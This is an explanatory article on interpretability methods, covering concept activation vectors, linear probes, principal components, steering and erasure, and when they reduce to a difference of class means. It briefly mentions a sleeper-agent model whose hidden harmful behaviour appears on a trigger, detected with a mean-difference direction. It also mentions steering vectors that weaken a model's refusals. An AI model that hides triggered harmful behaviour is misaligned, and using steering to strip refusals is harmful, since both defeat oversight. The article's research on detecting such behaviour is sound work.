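# When interpretability methods reduce to simple statistics

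## What does it mean for an interpretability method to reduce to a simple statistic?

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network represents and how it computes its outputs. Many of its methods produce a vector, a list of numbers meant to stand for a concept such as honesty in a language model or eyeglasses in an image model. Some methods with different names compute essentially the same vector. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki et al., 2026) compared 16 methods on image models, and three of them (DiffMean, FastCAV and PatCAV) gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99 in every experiment, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Up to a scale factor, all three formulas are the average over images with the concept minus the average over images without it, so their directions can differ only by rounding error.

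A method reduces to a simple statistic when a short calculation, such as a difference of averages, a projection, a principal component, or a linear fit, gives the same result. Some reductions are proven to hold on any data, while in other cases the method and the statistic only score similarly on one benchmark.

### Activations, directions and their uses

A neural network processes its input in layers. The activation at a layer is the vector of numbers, h, that the network holds there for one input, and in current language models it has several thousand entries. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a separate activation for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the activation after layer ℓ as a running sum, the residual stream:

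h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h₀ encodes the token itself. Each layer adds to the sum instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can still be present many layers later, and a researcher can measure or change it at any point in between.

Looking for a concept in a single entry of the vector, a neuron, often fails because one neuron commonly responds to several unrelated concepts. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, since one could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the model's weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine all the entries with different weights. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the distance of an activation along the right direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that pushing the activation along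 that direction changes the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others, and they list a fair number of counterexamples.

Once a researcher has a direction, it can serve to detect the concept, to steer the model or to erase the concept.

Detection means computing the score wᵀh (the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h) and calling the concept present when the score passes a threshold. One of the survey's examples is a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when its prompt contains a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues averaged the activations on a few prompts that ended in one answer, such as "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average on prompts that ended in the opposite answer. The resulting direction detected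 triggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 50%.

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues built such a vector from two matched sets of prompts, one that a model refuses and one that it answers. Moving activations along this vector strongly changed the model's tendency to refuse.

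Erasure removes the part of an activation h that lies along a unit vector v, leaving h − (vᵀh)v. The usual aim is that no linear classifier can recover the concept afterwards. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this condition holds if and only if examples with and without the concept have the same average activation.

The best direction for one use may not be the best for another. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish two vectors that people often confuse. One is perpendicular to the boundary between two classes, and the other is the direction an example would have to move to become its opposite. They differ when the model represents other features in directions that are not orthogonal to the concept's. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this difference in three language models.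 In all three, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best. A claim that two methods are equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the directions are used for.

### The statistics

Suppose each activation has a label y, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the two classes.

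The *mean difference* is δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the vector from the mean of the examples without the concept to the mean of the examples with it. It depends on the examples only through these two means.

The *projection* of h onto a vector v of length 1 is the number vᵀh, which measures how far h extends in the direction of v. Erasure subtracts the part of h in that direction, which is the vector (vᵀh)v.

*Cosine similarity* compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths: cos(a, b) = aᵀb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even a moderate cosine between two concept vectors is very unlikely to arise by chance.

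The *covariance* matrix, Σ, is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the overall mean. It records how strongly each pair of entries in h varies together, and the variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, is computed the same way inside each class, using that class's own mean, and then averaged across classes, so the gap between the classes does not count as variation.

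*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the unit vector u that maximizes uᵀΣu. *Eigenvalue and Generalized Eigenvalue Problems* (2019), a tutorial, shows that this vector is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction along which the data vary most. PCA doesn't use labels, so a principal component matches a concept only if that concept is the main source of variation in the vectors the researcher supplies.

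A *linear probe* predicts the label from the activation by ŷ = g(wᵀh + b). In logistic regression, the most common case, g converts the score into a probability, and training finds the w and b that best predict the labels. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the probe with the mean difference, since the probe's direction depends on all the training examples, not just the two class centres. The Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹δ, is a similar method that needs no iterative training. It maximises the variance between classes relative to the variance within them.

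*Whitening* replaces h by Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), which has equal variance in every direction and no correlation between entries. Some elaborate methods, such as the concept-erasure method *LEACE* (2023), differ from a plain projection mainly in this step.

These directions can differ widely on the same data. In an invented example, each activation has two entries. Half the examples have the concept, with mean (2, 1), and half lack it, with mean (0, 0). Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated, and the first has variance 4 while the second has variance 0.25. The mean difference is (2, 1). The Fisher discriminant divides each entry of that vector by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). It puts little weight on the first entry because the noise there is large, even though the class means differ more in that entry. The first principal component is roughly (1, 0.11), because most of the variation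 is in the first entry.

The mean difference has a cosine of 0.94 with the principal component and only 0.55 with the Fisher direction. This matters for detection because the class centres lie 1.2 within-class standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 2.2 along the Fisher direction. After the data are whitened with the within-class covariance, which here means dividing the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.5, the mean difference and the Fisher direction are both (1, 2). Whether a probe and a mean difference count as the same thing can therefore depend entirely on a preprocessing step.

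### Four grades of equivalence

In an *exact reduction*, two methods give the same output by algebra, whatever the data. PatCAV divides the covariance between activation and label by the variance of the label, which gives δ when the labels are 0 and 1. Many exact reductions hold only for the direction of the vectors, and differences in length can matter. FastCAV's raw vector is half of δ when the two classes are of equal size. Zaigrajew and colleagues normalise all their vectors, so this factor disappears in their benchmark, but adding the raw vectors with the same α would shift the activations half as far with FastCAV as with PatCAV.

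A *conditional reduction* holds only under an assumption about the data. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) starts from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. Between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with means m₁ and m₂, the best map is T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁), where the matrix A depends on the two covariances. If the covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map becomes T(x) = x + (m₂ − m₁), which is steering by the mean difference. If they are unequal, the map also has to change the covariance of the activations, which adding a single vector cannot do. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that to stop linear classifiers from telling the classes apart, the smallest edit in squared distance only has to match the means. It derives a different map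 for the case where the covariances must match as well.

*Close numerical agreement* means that the methods' outputs nearly coincide on the measured data, without a proof that they must. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic-regression directions with mean differences, layer by layer, in two language models. For compassion, the average cosine is 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it is 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. Without that last result, a researcher might have concluded that the methods were interchangeable. The paper suggests that Qwen's honest and dishonest examples overlap more, so the classifier rotates its boundary to separate them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one exception out of four results.

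A *performance tie*, in which two methods score alike on a task but compute different things, is weaker still. The *SWORDBENCH* results contain a clear case involving DiffMean and AurA. AurA weights each entry of the activation by how well that entry alone ranks images with the concept above images without it, and sets entries that do no better than chance to zero. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, both methods detect concepts with an AUROC of 0.83 and an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.49. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured collateral damage, the accuracy lost on a separate task when one projects the vector out of images that lack the concept. Accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points with DiffMean's vector and by 0.62 with AurA's.

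A tie on one benchmark therefore does not prove that two methods are the same, since the benchmark may be too coarse to distinguish them. Conversely, if three algebraically identical methods find the same direction, that is one result, not three independent confirmations. Anyone who mistakes a conditional reduction for an exact one may apply it to data where the condition fails.

### What a reduction changes

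Reductions are useful partly because they can save a lot of computation. An average takes one pass through the data, with no training and no settings to tune. A reduction can also make results less dependent on chance. Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction in unlabelled pairs of opposite statements, using gradual optimisation from a random starting point. Schouten and Bloem replaced the optimisation with an eigenvalue problem, the same type of calculation as PCA. Where the original gave stable results, their version matched its accuracy almost exactly. On one dataset, SNLI, the original's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 random starts, while one of their two closed-form versions gave a single answer with 82% accuracy. Matching accuracy alone doesn't show that the methods find the same vectors, although their analysis of the original objective gives some reason to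 expect the match.

A reduction can also explain why a method works and where it should stop working. According to the transport argument, steering by a mean difference assumes that activations with and without the concept form clouds of the same shape in different places. Abdullaev and colleagues found that real activations often fall into several clusters. To relax the assumption, they built a method that blends a separate shift for each matched pair of clusters, and it controlled model behaviour better than a single global vector.

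Most of the controversy concerns claims about what a method has revealed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. They fixed parts of these networks at random values, or kept them close to random values. The constrained networks scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to a model. Such scores therefore cannot serve as evidence that training found the model's own features, because a network largely prevented from finding them scores nearly as well. The result does not show that the trained dictionaries are random.

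An exact reduction has stronger implications, because the elaborate method's vector then supports only the conclusions that the plain statistic supports. Barez and colleagues argue that an accurate probe shows only that information can be decoded from an activation, and that successful steering shows causal influence but not how the model produces the behaviour. If a sophisticated procedure returns δ, those limits apply to it too, however much theory was used to derive it. The vector may still be very useful, as the sleeper-agent detector was.

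## When do a mean difference, a linear probe and a principal component give the same direction?

The three directions coincide if activations within each class vary equally in every direction. If they vary more in some directions than in others, the mean difference is unaffected, but a probe tilts away from the high-variance directions and a principal component tilts towards them. The size of these tilts depends on the within-class covariance and on the length of the mean difference, δ. For a probe, it also depends on training time and the regularization penalty.

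One small example can illustrate all of these cases. Suppose activations have two entries, the two classes are equally large, and the mean difference is δ = (2, 0). Both classes have the same within-class covariance Σ_W, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. On a plot, the classes are two long, narrow clouds that slope upwards at 45 degrees, one of them two units to the right of the other.

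### Probes and the mean difference

The direction of an ideal probe follows from a short calculation. Assume that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. The log of the ratio between the two densities at a point h is

−½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The terms that are quadratic in h cancel because the covariances are equal. This leaves a linear score with weights Σ⁻¹δ, the Fisher discriminant. Most textbooks derive it this way under the name linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The score increases with the likelihood ratio, so no other score can reach a higher AUROC in this setting, as Sadeghi and Becker point out.

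With unlimited data, logistic regression also converges to Σ⁻¹δ, because its assumption that the log odds of the label are linear in h is exactly true here. Marks and Tegmark (2023) state this result in *The Geometry of Truth* for two classes centred at θ and −θ. The length of the weight vector must be unconstrained, since a limit on it acts as a penalty and changes the direction.

A least-squares probe needs no Gaussian assumption. Its weights are Σ_x⁻¹Cov(h, y), where Σ_x is the covariance of all the data and Cov(h, y) is the covariance of each entry with the label. For balanced classes, Σ_x = Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ, and Cov(h, y) is a multiple of δ. Multiplying Σ_x by the discriminant gives

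Σ_x(Σ_W⁻¹δ) = (1 + ¼δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ)δ

The right-hand side is a multiple of δ, so Σ_x⁻¹δ and Σ_W⁻¹δ point in the same direction. The least-squares probe and the discriminant therefore give exactly the same direction on any data for which the inverses exist.

The discriminant and δ agree when the class covariances are equal and spherical, which is the condition given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Then Σ = cI for some number c, so Σ⁻¹δ = δ/c. A weaker condition is enough, which is that δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that the noise along δ is uncorrelated with the noise at right angles to it.

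The example violates this condition. Its Σ_W⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8), which lies 39 degrees below δ. The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it can't separate them on its own. But it shares most of its noise with the first entry, so subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first cancels much of that noise. The class means are 2 standard deviations apart along δ and 3.3 apart along the discriminant. For Gaussian classes, using the discriminant instead of δ raises accuracy from 84% to 95%.

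In practice, Σ⁻¹ is hard to come by. *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that the sample covariance becomes ill-conditioned or singular when the number of entries approaches or exceeds the number of examples. With 4,096 entries and 500 examples it has no inverse at all. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ

At λ = 0, this direction is the discriminant, and it approaches δ as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker show that adding λI is equivalent, up to scale, to blending Σ_W with a spherical covariance of the same total variance. The spherical covariance gets weight λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the average variance per entry. In the example, τ is 1, so λ = 1 gives the two covariances equal weight, and the direction is 22 degrees from δ. At λ = 10, it is 4 degrees from δ.

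Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, behaves the same way. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko et al., 2025) shows that when the classes are balanced and the penalty is large, the weights tend towards a multiple of δ, because the penalty outweighs the covariance in the matrix that the method inverts. "A linear probe" can therefore mean any of a range of directions, and two researchers with the same data could report probes almost 39 degrees apart only because they chose different penalties.

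Estimating the mean difference doesn't require inverting a matrix, but the estimate does have sampling error. Schnoor and colleagues give its covariance as Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₀/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With 100 examples per class, the error in the two-entry example is typically about 4 degrees. The total error grows with the number of entries. With 4,096 uncorrelated entries of variance 1 and δ still of length 2, the random error would have a length of about 9, more than four times the length of δ. Variance is less evenly spread in real activations, so this is closer to a worst case, but it shows that a simple formula doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of δ.

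### How training moves a probe away from δ

Gradient descent doesn't jump to the ideal direction. It starts somewhere, usually at or near zero, and Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, work out where the first step of logistic regression goes. Each example pushes the weights by its own activation h times the error y − σ(wᵀh), where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. When w = 0, every predicted probability is ½. Every example with the concept then contributes ½h, and every example without it contributes −½h. With N examples in each class and a step size of η, the new weights are

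w = (η/4N)(Σh₊ − Σh₋) = (η/4)δ

Here Σh₊ and Σh₋ are the sums of the activations with and without the concept. The identity holds exactly for any balanced dataset, whatever the distribution.

If the classes have unequal shares π₁ and π₀, the first step points along π₁μ₁ − π₀μ₀ instead of δ, and that direction depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the overall mean from the activations beforehand makes the first step point along δ again.

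From the second step on, examples that the probe already classifies well contribute less, and the direction starts to drift. In the two-entry example, with plenty of data, it drifts towards the discriminant at −39 degrees. With fewer examples than entries, it usually drifts towards a different direction, because some flat boundary can then separate the training examples perfectly. In that case, longer weights always lower the loss, so the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. *Ideal Paths for Approximating Logistic Gradient Descent Trajectories at Large Initialization* (2026) cites a theorem by Soudry and colleagues that the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. That direction depends on a few examples close to the boundary, whereas δ gives equal weight to every example in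 a class.

A cosine near 1 between a logistic probe and a mean difference is therefore hard to interpret without the training details. The data may satisfy the eigenvector condition, or the researcher may have stopped training early or used a heavy penalty, either of which would make the two directions match on almost any data.

### Weights and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with an example of two channels. The first records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who read large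 weights as evidence of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

They call the weights a filter, which extracts the signal, and contrast it with the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single probe with weights w, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w. With a least-squares probe this gives

Σ_x w = Σ_xΣ_x⁻¹Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y) = π₁π₀δ

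For labels of 0 and 1, the last step is the identity behind PatCAV. Multiplying the probe's weights by the data covariance gives the direction of the mean difference exactly, on any data. In the two-entry example, Σ_W times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along δ, and Σ_x gives the same direction. Haufe and colleagues conclude that least-squares classification predicts the label better than any single channel does, but that its pattern contains only what one could get by examining the channels one at a time.

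For probes with a penalty or a different loss, the identity is only approximate. Haufe and colleagues tested the approximation on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements on 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with a weak signal. The raw weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern, and those of two penalised versions reached 0.65 and 0.76. After multiplication by the data covariance, all of them reached at least 0.96. So did the covariance of each channel with the label, which is δ up to scale, and the differences among these higher correlations were not statistically significant. However, the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions, since the distractor and the noise were unrelated to the label.

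That assumption matters because, if another process tends to occur together with the one under study, the pattern shows both. The same applies to δ in a language model. If the true statements in a dataset are also shorter than the false ones, the mean difference is partly a direction for length.

The choice of units also affects whether a probe's weights and the mean difference δ point in the same direction. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that multiplying one entry of every activation by γ multiplies that entry of δ by γ and divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by γ. If both vectors start as (1, 1) and γ is 1,000 for the first entry, the mean difference becomes (1000, 1) and the weight vector becomes (0.001, 1), so the two are almost perpendicular. The probe's predictions don't change, and neither does wᵀδ, the gap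 between the average scores of the two classes. Researchers who compare the two directions should therefore say how they scaled the activations.

Pahde and colleagues also inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical images. The mean difference was closer to the inserted concept's direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a maximum-margin classifier) were at all 13 convolutional layers of one network, but the classifier's weights separated the classes better. They defined the concept's direction as the change in activation when they added the concept to an image. This is itself a difference of activations, so the comparison favors the mean difference.

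### Principal components and contrast pairs

In PCA, δ can affect the result only by adding variance. For balanced classes, the term ¼δδᵀ in the total covariance adds ¼‖δ‖² of variance along δ. In the example this is one extra unit in the first entry, and the matrix becomes

Σ_x = [2, 0.8; 0.8, 1]

with a semicolon between the rows. Its first component lies 29 degrees above δ, tilted towards the long axis of the clouds. The discriminant lies below δ because it avoids that axis, so the probe and the principal component are 68 degrees apart.

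Researchers often apply PCA to contrast pairs instead. For each pair they take the difference d between the activation with the concept and the activation without it. The average of these differences is δ, and the average of their outer products splits into two parts:

average of ddᵀ = Cov(d) + δδᵀ

The left-hand side is the uncentred second moment. Its top component approaches the direction of δ when ‖δ‖² is large compared with the variance of the differences. But standard PCA first subtracts the mean of the differences, which is δ. This step, called centring, removes the δδᵀ term and leaves only Cov(d). The top component is then the direction in which the differences vary most across pairs, which need not be related to the concept.

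If each pair consists of two independently drawn examples, Cov(d) is 2Σ_W. In the example, the uncentred matrix is [6, 1.6; 1.6, 2], and its top component lies 19 degrees from δ. The centred matrix is [2, 1.6; 1.6, 2], and its top component lies 45 degrees from δ, along the long axis of the clouds. Doubling the class separation to δ = (4, 0) brings the uncentred component to within 6 degrees of δ and leaves the centred one at 45 degrees.

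The two members of a good contrast pair are correlated because they share a topic and most of their wording, and subtraction removes what they share. If this cancels 90% of the variance in the differences, the uncentred component is only 2 degrees from δ, but the centred one hasn't moved, because shrinking Cov(d) evenly does not change its axes. With perfect pairs, every difference is the same vector, and the uncentred component recovers it exactly. The centred component doesn't exist in that case, as Im and Li observe, because no variance is left. Reversing the order of a random half of the pairs avoids the problem, because it makes the average difference roughly zero and leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so centring has almost no effect.

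The table gives the five directions in the example, first with a correlation of 0.8 and then with a correlation of zero. The accuracies are for Gaussian classes with a threshold midway between the means.

| Direction | Angle from δ, correlation 0.8 | Accuracy, correlation 0.8 | Angle from δ, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0° | 84% | 0° |
| Discriminant or least-squares probe | −39° | 95% | 0° |
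| First component of all the data | +29° | 75% | 0° |
| Uncentred component of pair differences | +19° | 78% | 0° |
| Centred component of pair differences | +45° | 70% | undefined |

Without the correlation, Σ_W is the identity, and four of the five directions align with δ. All four classify with 84% accuracy, because the probe no longer has any shared noise to cancel. The centred component has no unique direction, since the differences vary equally in every direction. PCA would still return a vector on a finite sample, but its direction would be random.

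Zero correlation isn't enough to make the principal components match δ. If the correlation stays at zero but the variance of the second entry rises from 1 to 4, the discriminant still equals δ, because δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. But the second entry now has the most variance, both in the data as a whole and in the uncentred pair differences, so the first principal component of each is at 90 degrees to δ and can't distinguish the classes. A probe matches δ if the noise along δ is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions, but a principal component matches only if δ is also the direction with the most variance.

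### Why δ is a safe direction for editing

The discriminant is better than δ at detection, but Im and Li give one reason to steer with δ. If a researcher adds the same vector v to every activation without the concept, the average squared distance to the matching activation with the concept is smallest when v = δ, because a mean minimises squared error. This holds for any data with finite means, but it doesn't show that squared error is the right target for steering.

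Their experiments gave mixed results on that point. They steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or accepting correction, and tuned the strength of each vector separately. Averaged over the seven multiple-choice tests, accuracy was 75% with the mean difference, 57% with a logistic classifier's direction and 53% with either kind of principal component. For the one behaviour they plotted, the classifier's vector had a similar direction to δ but was much shorter, which may explain some of its lower accuracy. In open-ended answers, the classifier's vector had the largest effect on three of the seven behaviours. When the model already preferred the right answer, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, while the classifier's vector raised it slightly.

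Nora Belrose, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, gives another defense of δ. Suppose the model uses some linear score η(h) = βᵀh + α for the concept, but the researcher doesn't know β. The researcher's labels may be noisy, or they may describe a concept that only correlates with the model's own. Belrose assumes only that η is admissible, meaning that it predicts the labels with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss function must be convex and monotonic, where monotonic means that a higher score never increases the loss on an example with the concept and never decreases it on one without.

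Her first theorem is that every admissible predictor has a positive inner product with the mean difference, βᵀδ > 0. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose βᵀδ ≤ 0. Then the average score of examples with the concept is no higher than that of examples without it.
2. Replace each example's score by the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot increase the expected loss (Jensen's inequality).
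3. Move both class averages to the overall average. Scores of examples with the concept go up or stay put, and the other scores go down or stay put, so a monotonic loss cannot increase here either.
4. Every example now has the same score. The original predictor was therefore no better than a constant, which contradicts the assumption.

So no linear predictor beats a constant when δ = 0, which is the condition for erasure. The second theorem proves the converse, that any β with βᵀδ > 0 becomes admissible after a suitable rescaling and choice of α. This holds because adding a tiny multiple of βᵀh to the best constant changes the loss at a rate proportional to −βᵀδ, so the loss falls.

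Belrose's third theorem shows that, among steering vectors u of length 1, δ/‖δ‖ has the best worst-case effect over all admissible predictors. Adding u changes the model's score by βᵀu. By the first theorem, an edit along δ raises the score of every admissible predictor. For any u that points in another direction, there is a β with βᵀδ > 0 and βᵀu < 0, and this β is admissible by the second theorem. If the model uses that β, adding u lowers its score.

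In the two-entry example, the discriminant direction (1, −0.8) fails in this way if the model reads the concept through β = (1, 2). The inner product of β with δ is 2, but with the discriminant it is −0.6, so steering along the best possible probe would suppress the concept. This β classifies only about 64% of the examples correctly, but the theorem has to cover it because it does better than a constant prediction.

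However, if the model actually reads the concept along the discriminant, an edit along δ achieves only 78% of the effect of an equally long edit along the discriminant. The theorem also guarantees only the sign of the effect, not a minimum size, because an admissible predictor can have arbitrarily small weights. Unlike the angle between a probe and δ, the argument doesn't depend on the choice of units, because rescaling the entries doesn't change the sign of βᵀu as long as one transforms β and u consistently.

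How well these results apply to real models depends mostly on whether the model reads the concept linearly. If a concept is present whenever some entry is far from zero in either direction, the two classes can have the same mean. Then δ is zero and the theorems give no direction, even though a simple nonlinear rule separates the classes perfectly. The theorems can also fail less obviously, when δ isn't zero but the model responds to the square of the entry. Increasing the entry then strengthens the concept where the entry is positive and weakens it where the entry is negative, so no single vector, including δ, strengthens the concept for every input.

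The convexity assumption is less restrictive in practice, since cross-entropy (used in logistic regression) and hinge loss (used in support vector machines) both satisfy Belrose's conditions. Squared error isn't monotonic, because it also penalizes scores that overshoot, but a direct calculation gives the same conclusion that a least-squares predictor beats a constant only if βᵀδ > 0.

The first theorem is false for plain accuracy, which is not convex. In a one-dimensional counterexample, every example without the concept has activation 0, 90% of the examples with the concept have activation 1, and the other 10% have activation −100. The rule "present if above 0.5" is right 95% of the time on balanced data, yet the mean difference δ is −9.1, so an edit along δ pushes activations away from 90% of the positive examples. Switching to a convex loss does not fix this, because any probe that beats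 a constant under such a loss must also have a negative weight. A few extreme activations can mislead both the mean difference and the probe, and their agreement is then no evidence that either has the right direction.

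## Which concept vectors and steering vectors are the mean difference under another name?

Pattern-CAV and FastCAV, two methods for finding concepts in image networks, return a vector in the same direction as the mean difference δ on any dataset with yes-or-no labels, though its length may differ. Contrastive Activation Addition, a standard way to steer language models, returns δ exactly. Other steering methods return δ only if the data meet certain conditions. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but sometimes has nearly the same effect as adding one constant vector.

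### How TCAV uses a concept vector

In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures whether a concept such as stripes affects how an image network recognises a class such as zebras. It has five steps:

1. Collect images that show stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine (SVM), to separate the two sets. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
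4. For each of many zebra images, compute the gradient g of the network's zebra score with respect to the activation at that layer. The sensitivity gᵀv is the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activation moves along v.
5. Report the fraction of zebra images for which gᵀv is positive. This fraction is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means that moving towards stripes raises the zebra score for almost every zebra image, a score near 0 means that it lowers the zebra score for almost every one, and 0.5 is neutral. The score depends partly on which random images are used, so researchers repeat the procedure with many random sets and disregard concepts whose scores are not statistically significant.

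*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classifier's accuracy, which shows whether the layer encodes the concept, from the TCAV score, which shows whether the network's prediction depends on it. The score uses only the sign of gᵀv, the dot product of the gradient and the concept vector, so multiplying v by a positive number doesn't change it. Two methods whose vectors differ only in length therefore give the same TCAV score, though they are not interchangeable in steering.

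### Pattern-CAV and FastCAV

A classifier's weights tilt away from directions with a lot of noise, so they can be a poor guide to where the concept itself lies. Pahde and colleagues designed Pattern-CAV to avoid this problem by reversing the regression. Instead of predicting the label y from the activation h, they predict each entry of the activation from the label:

h ≈ vy + b

The least-squares solution for v is Cov(h, y)/Var(y). Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of examples with and without the concept, so that the overall mean activation is π₁μ₁ + π₀μ₀. With labels of 1 and 0, the covariance is

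Cov(h, y) = π₁μ₁ − π₁(π₁μ₁ + π₀μ₀) = π₁π₀(μ₁ − μ₀) = π₁π₀δ

The variance of the label is π₁π₀, so the ratio is exactly δ. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the ratio is δ/2. Pahde and colleagues prove this reduction in their appendix. They also point out that the regression form is more general because it allows added constraints such as sparsity. With graded labels, such as the brightness of an image, the regression still gives a slope, although there are no two class means to compare.

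Pattern-CAV reduces to the mean difference, so their experiments on it also test the mean difference. In one experiment, they trained three networks on synthetic pictures of ten classes of birds. A single body part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, and all other parts were random. A network could only succeed by using the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. The score was as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks with Pattern-CAV, but for only one with classifier weights.

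They also used concept vectors to repair networks that had learned a shortcut. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin cancer dataset, trained networks on it, and then fine-tuned them with a penalty on (gᵀv)², which discourages the output from depending on v. In one network, the timestamp accounted for 62% of the relevance, a measure of how much each region of an image contributes to the output, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with Pattern-CAV reduced this to 26%, while four kinds of classifier weights left it between 54% and 60%. In another network, Pattern-CAV raised accuracy on images with timestamps from 54% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. The classifier vectors kept clean accuracy at 82% or higher but did much less to reduce the effect of the timestamps.

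FastCAV had a different purpose, which was speed. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, wanted to analyse layers with hundreds of thousands of entries, where training an SVM for every concept and every random set takes a long time. They replaced the classifier with the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples:

μ₁ − (π₁μ₁ + π₀μ₀) = (1 − π₁)μ₁ − π₀μ₀ = π₀δ

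FastCAV is therefore δ times the share of examples without the concept. With 60 concept images and 60 random ones, it is 0.5δ. With 60 concept images and 540 random ones, it is 0.9δ, and with 540 concept images and 60 random ones, it is 0.1δ. The direction is the same in every case, so the normalised vectors are identical. Class balance affects how accurately a sample estimates δ, because the mean of the smaller class has more sampling error, but it affects both methods equally.

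Both methods are insensitive to the class shares because they subtract the overall mean. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) write the Pattern-CAV regression without the intercept b and with labels of 1 and −1. As written, that regression returns π₁μ₁ − π₀μ₀, which points along δ if the classes are balanced or the activations have mean zero. Otherwise, the class shares change the direction.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also derive the difference of means, but only as an expected value, and they assume Gaussian activations and classes of equal size. The algebra above shows that neither assumption is necessary. Their claim that FastCAV matches the Fisher discriminant doesn't require Gaussian activations either, because a spherical within-class covariance is enough.

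The FastCAV paper measured the speed-up over the SVM on eight image models, with 60 concept images and 60 random images for each vector. FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and up to 64 times faster. For one large model, FastCAV took 6 seconds per vector and the SVM took 302, averaged over the layers studied. For another, the SVM runs exceeded the four-day limit. In the seven models with results for both methods, accuracy was about the same, at 82% to 95% for FastCAV and 81% to 93% for the SVM. The two methods' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90.

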